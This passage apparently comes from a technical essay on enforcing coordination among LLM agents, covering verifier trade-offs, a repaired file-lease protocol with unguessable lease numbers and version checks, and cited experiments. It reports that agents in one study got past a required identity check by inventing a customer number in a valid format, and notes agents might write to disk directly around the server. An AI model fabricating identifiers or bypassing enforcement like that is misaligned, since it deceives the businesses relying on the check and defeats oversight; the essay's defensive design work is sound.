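A monitor can enforce the order of steps and exclusive access to a resource because it sees every request and can refuse it. With the right protocol, this also rules out deadlock among agents that keep acting. The monitor can't check whether the content of a permitted message is right. In the auction experiment of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, each bidder's best strategy under the rules was to bid what the item was worth to it. One language model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, although both followed the auction format.

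Enforcement can also prevent agents from completing their work. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". The paper therefore adjusts its verifier to admit as many correct actions as possible while keeping the harmful share of admitted actions below a limit.

It is unclear how bad this trade-off can be. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Blocking stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking any. They recovered from a blocked action in at most 21% of cases. They often got past the required identity check by inventing a customer number in the right form. In TraceFix, by contrast, blocking was associated with more completed tasks. One likely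 reason is that each agent's prompt contained a permitted way to finish, which the agent could return to after a rejection. Dantas and colleagues note that the evidence for such a large loss comes from one study, and stronger models may recover more often.

The coordinator can partly enforce punctuality. It can guarantee that B gets the file after 30 seconds by taking it away from A, but nothing can guarantee that A will have finished by then.

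### The repaired lease

In the original lease protocol, A had to notice that its lease had run out. In the repaired protocol, the file server checks this instead. Each lease comes with a number that A must include when it saves, and the server rejects the save if the number is out of date.

Kleppmann recommends a version of this in which the server rejects a save once it has processed one with a higher number. That isn't enough here, because in the lease model A's late save always arrives before B's first save, when the server hasn't yet received B's number. The coordinator has to notify the server of the new lease before giving the file to B. The server must also compare the number and write the file in one indivisible step, because otherwise a pause could occur between the two.

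Only one entry in the model changes. When the coordinator has lent the file to B and receives saveA, it rejects the edit and stays in its current state instead of moving to LateWrite. No run can then reach LateWrite, even if the engineer removes the 35-second limit and lets A save at any time, so the result no longer depends on how fast A is or what it intends.

The real system has to match the model in two respects. First, A must be able to change the file only through the server. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands might write to the disk directly, so only the server can have permission to do that. Second, A must be unable to invent a valid lease number. Given Sah's results with made-up customer numbers, a long random code for each lease is safer than counting 1, 2, 3.

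Rejecting late writes doesn't prevent every lost update. After a rejection, A could wait for its next lease and then save its old edit, which would erase whatever B has written in the meantime. To prevent this, the server can also require A to state which version of the file it last read, and reject the save if the file has changed since.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced such an outdated write, a silent lost update, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Khan proved that two systems always prevent agents from committing work based on outdated data. One locks the data while an agent is working, which multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other lets agents work in parallel and rejects a result if the data has changed. It used about 8% more tokens on one workload, with no clear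 increase on the others. A third system skipped the check for agents that only read data, and on one workload 3% of sessions produced outdated results without any warning.

Even with the version check, A could read B's changes and then save its own old text over them. The server would accept the save because the lease is valid and the version is current. Only a check of the content, such as a test of the finished program, could reveal the mistake.

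What the repair leaves open is how much work the server throws away. If A's editing time is uniform between 5 and 35 seconds, the probability of 1/6 is still there, but it is now the probability that A loses its edit. The engineer can trade lost edits against B's waiting time by changing the length of the lease:

| Length of lease | Late writes | Rejected edits, uniform editing time | Rejected edits, three-stage editing time | B's longest wait |
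|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | none | 50% | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 25 seconds | none | 33% | 17% | 25 seconds |
| 30 seconds | none | 17% | 2% | 30 seconds |
| 35 seconds | none | 0% | 0% | 35 seconds |

The second and last columns hold for any agent. The rejection rates and the time lost to retries depend on how A's editing times are distributed, so in a larger model the engineer would estimate them by sampling. With a 30-second lease, uniform editing times and independent attempts, A has on average one rejected edit for every five that succeed. A rejected edit takes 32.5 seconds on average, so A discards an average of 6.5 seconds of work per successful edit, and also spends time waiting for new leases.

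These estimates can be as wrong as any others. If A moves on to long files and needs 50 seconds for each, the server will reject every save, and A will keep trying without ever finishing. But a wrong estimate now wastes work instead of damaging a file. The server can also log every rejection, so the engineer can measure the rejection rate on real leases from the first day without risking a late write.
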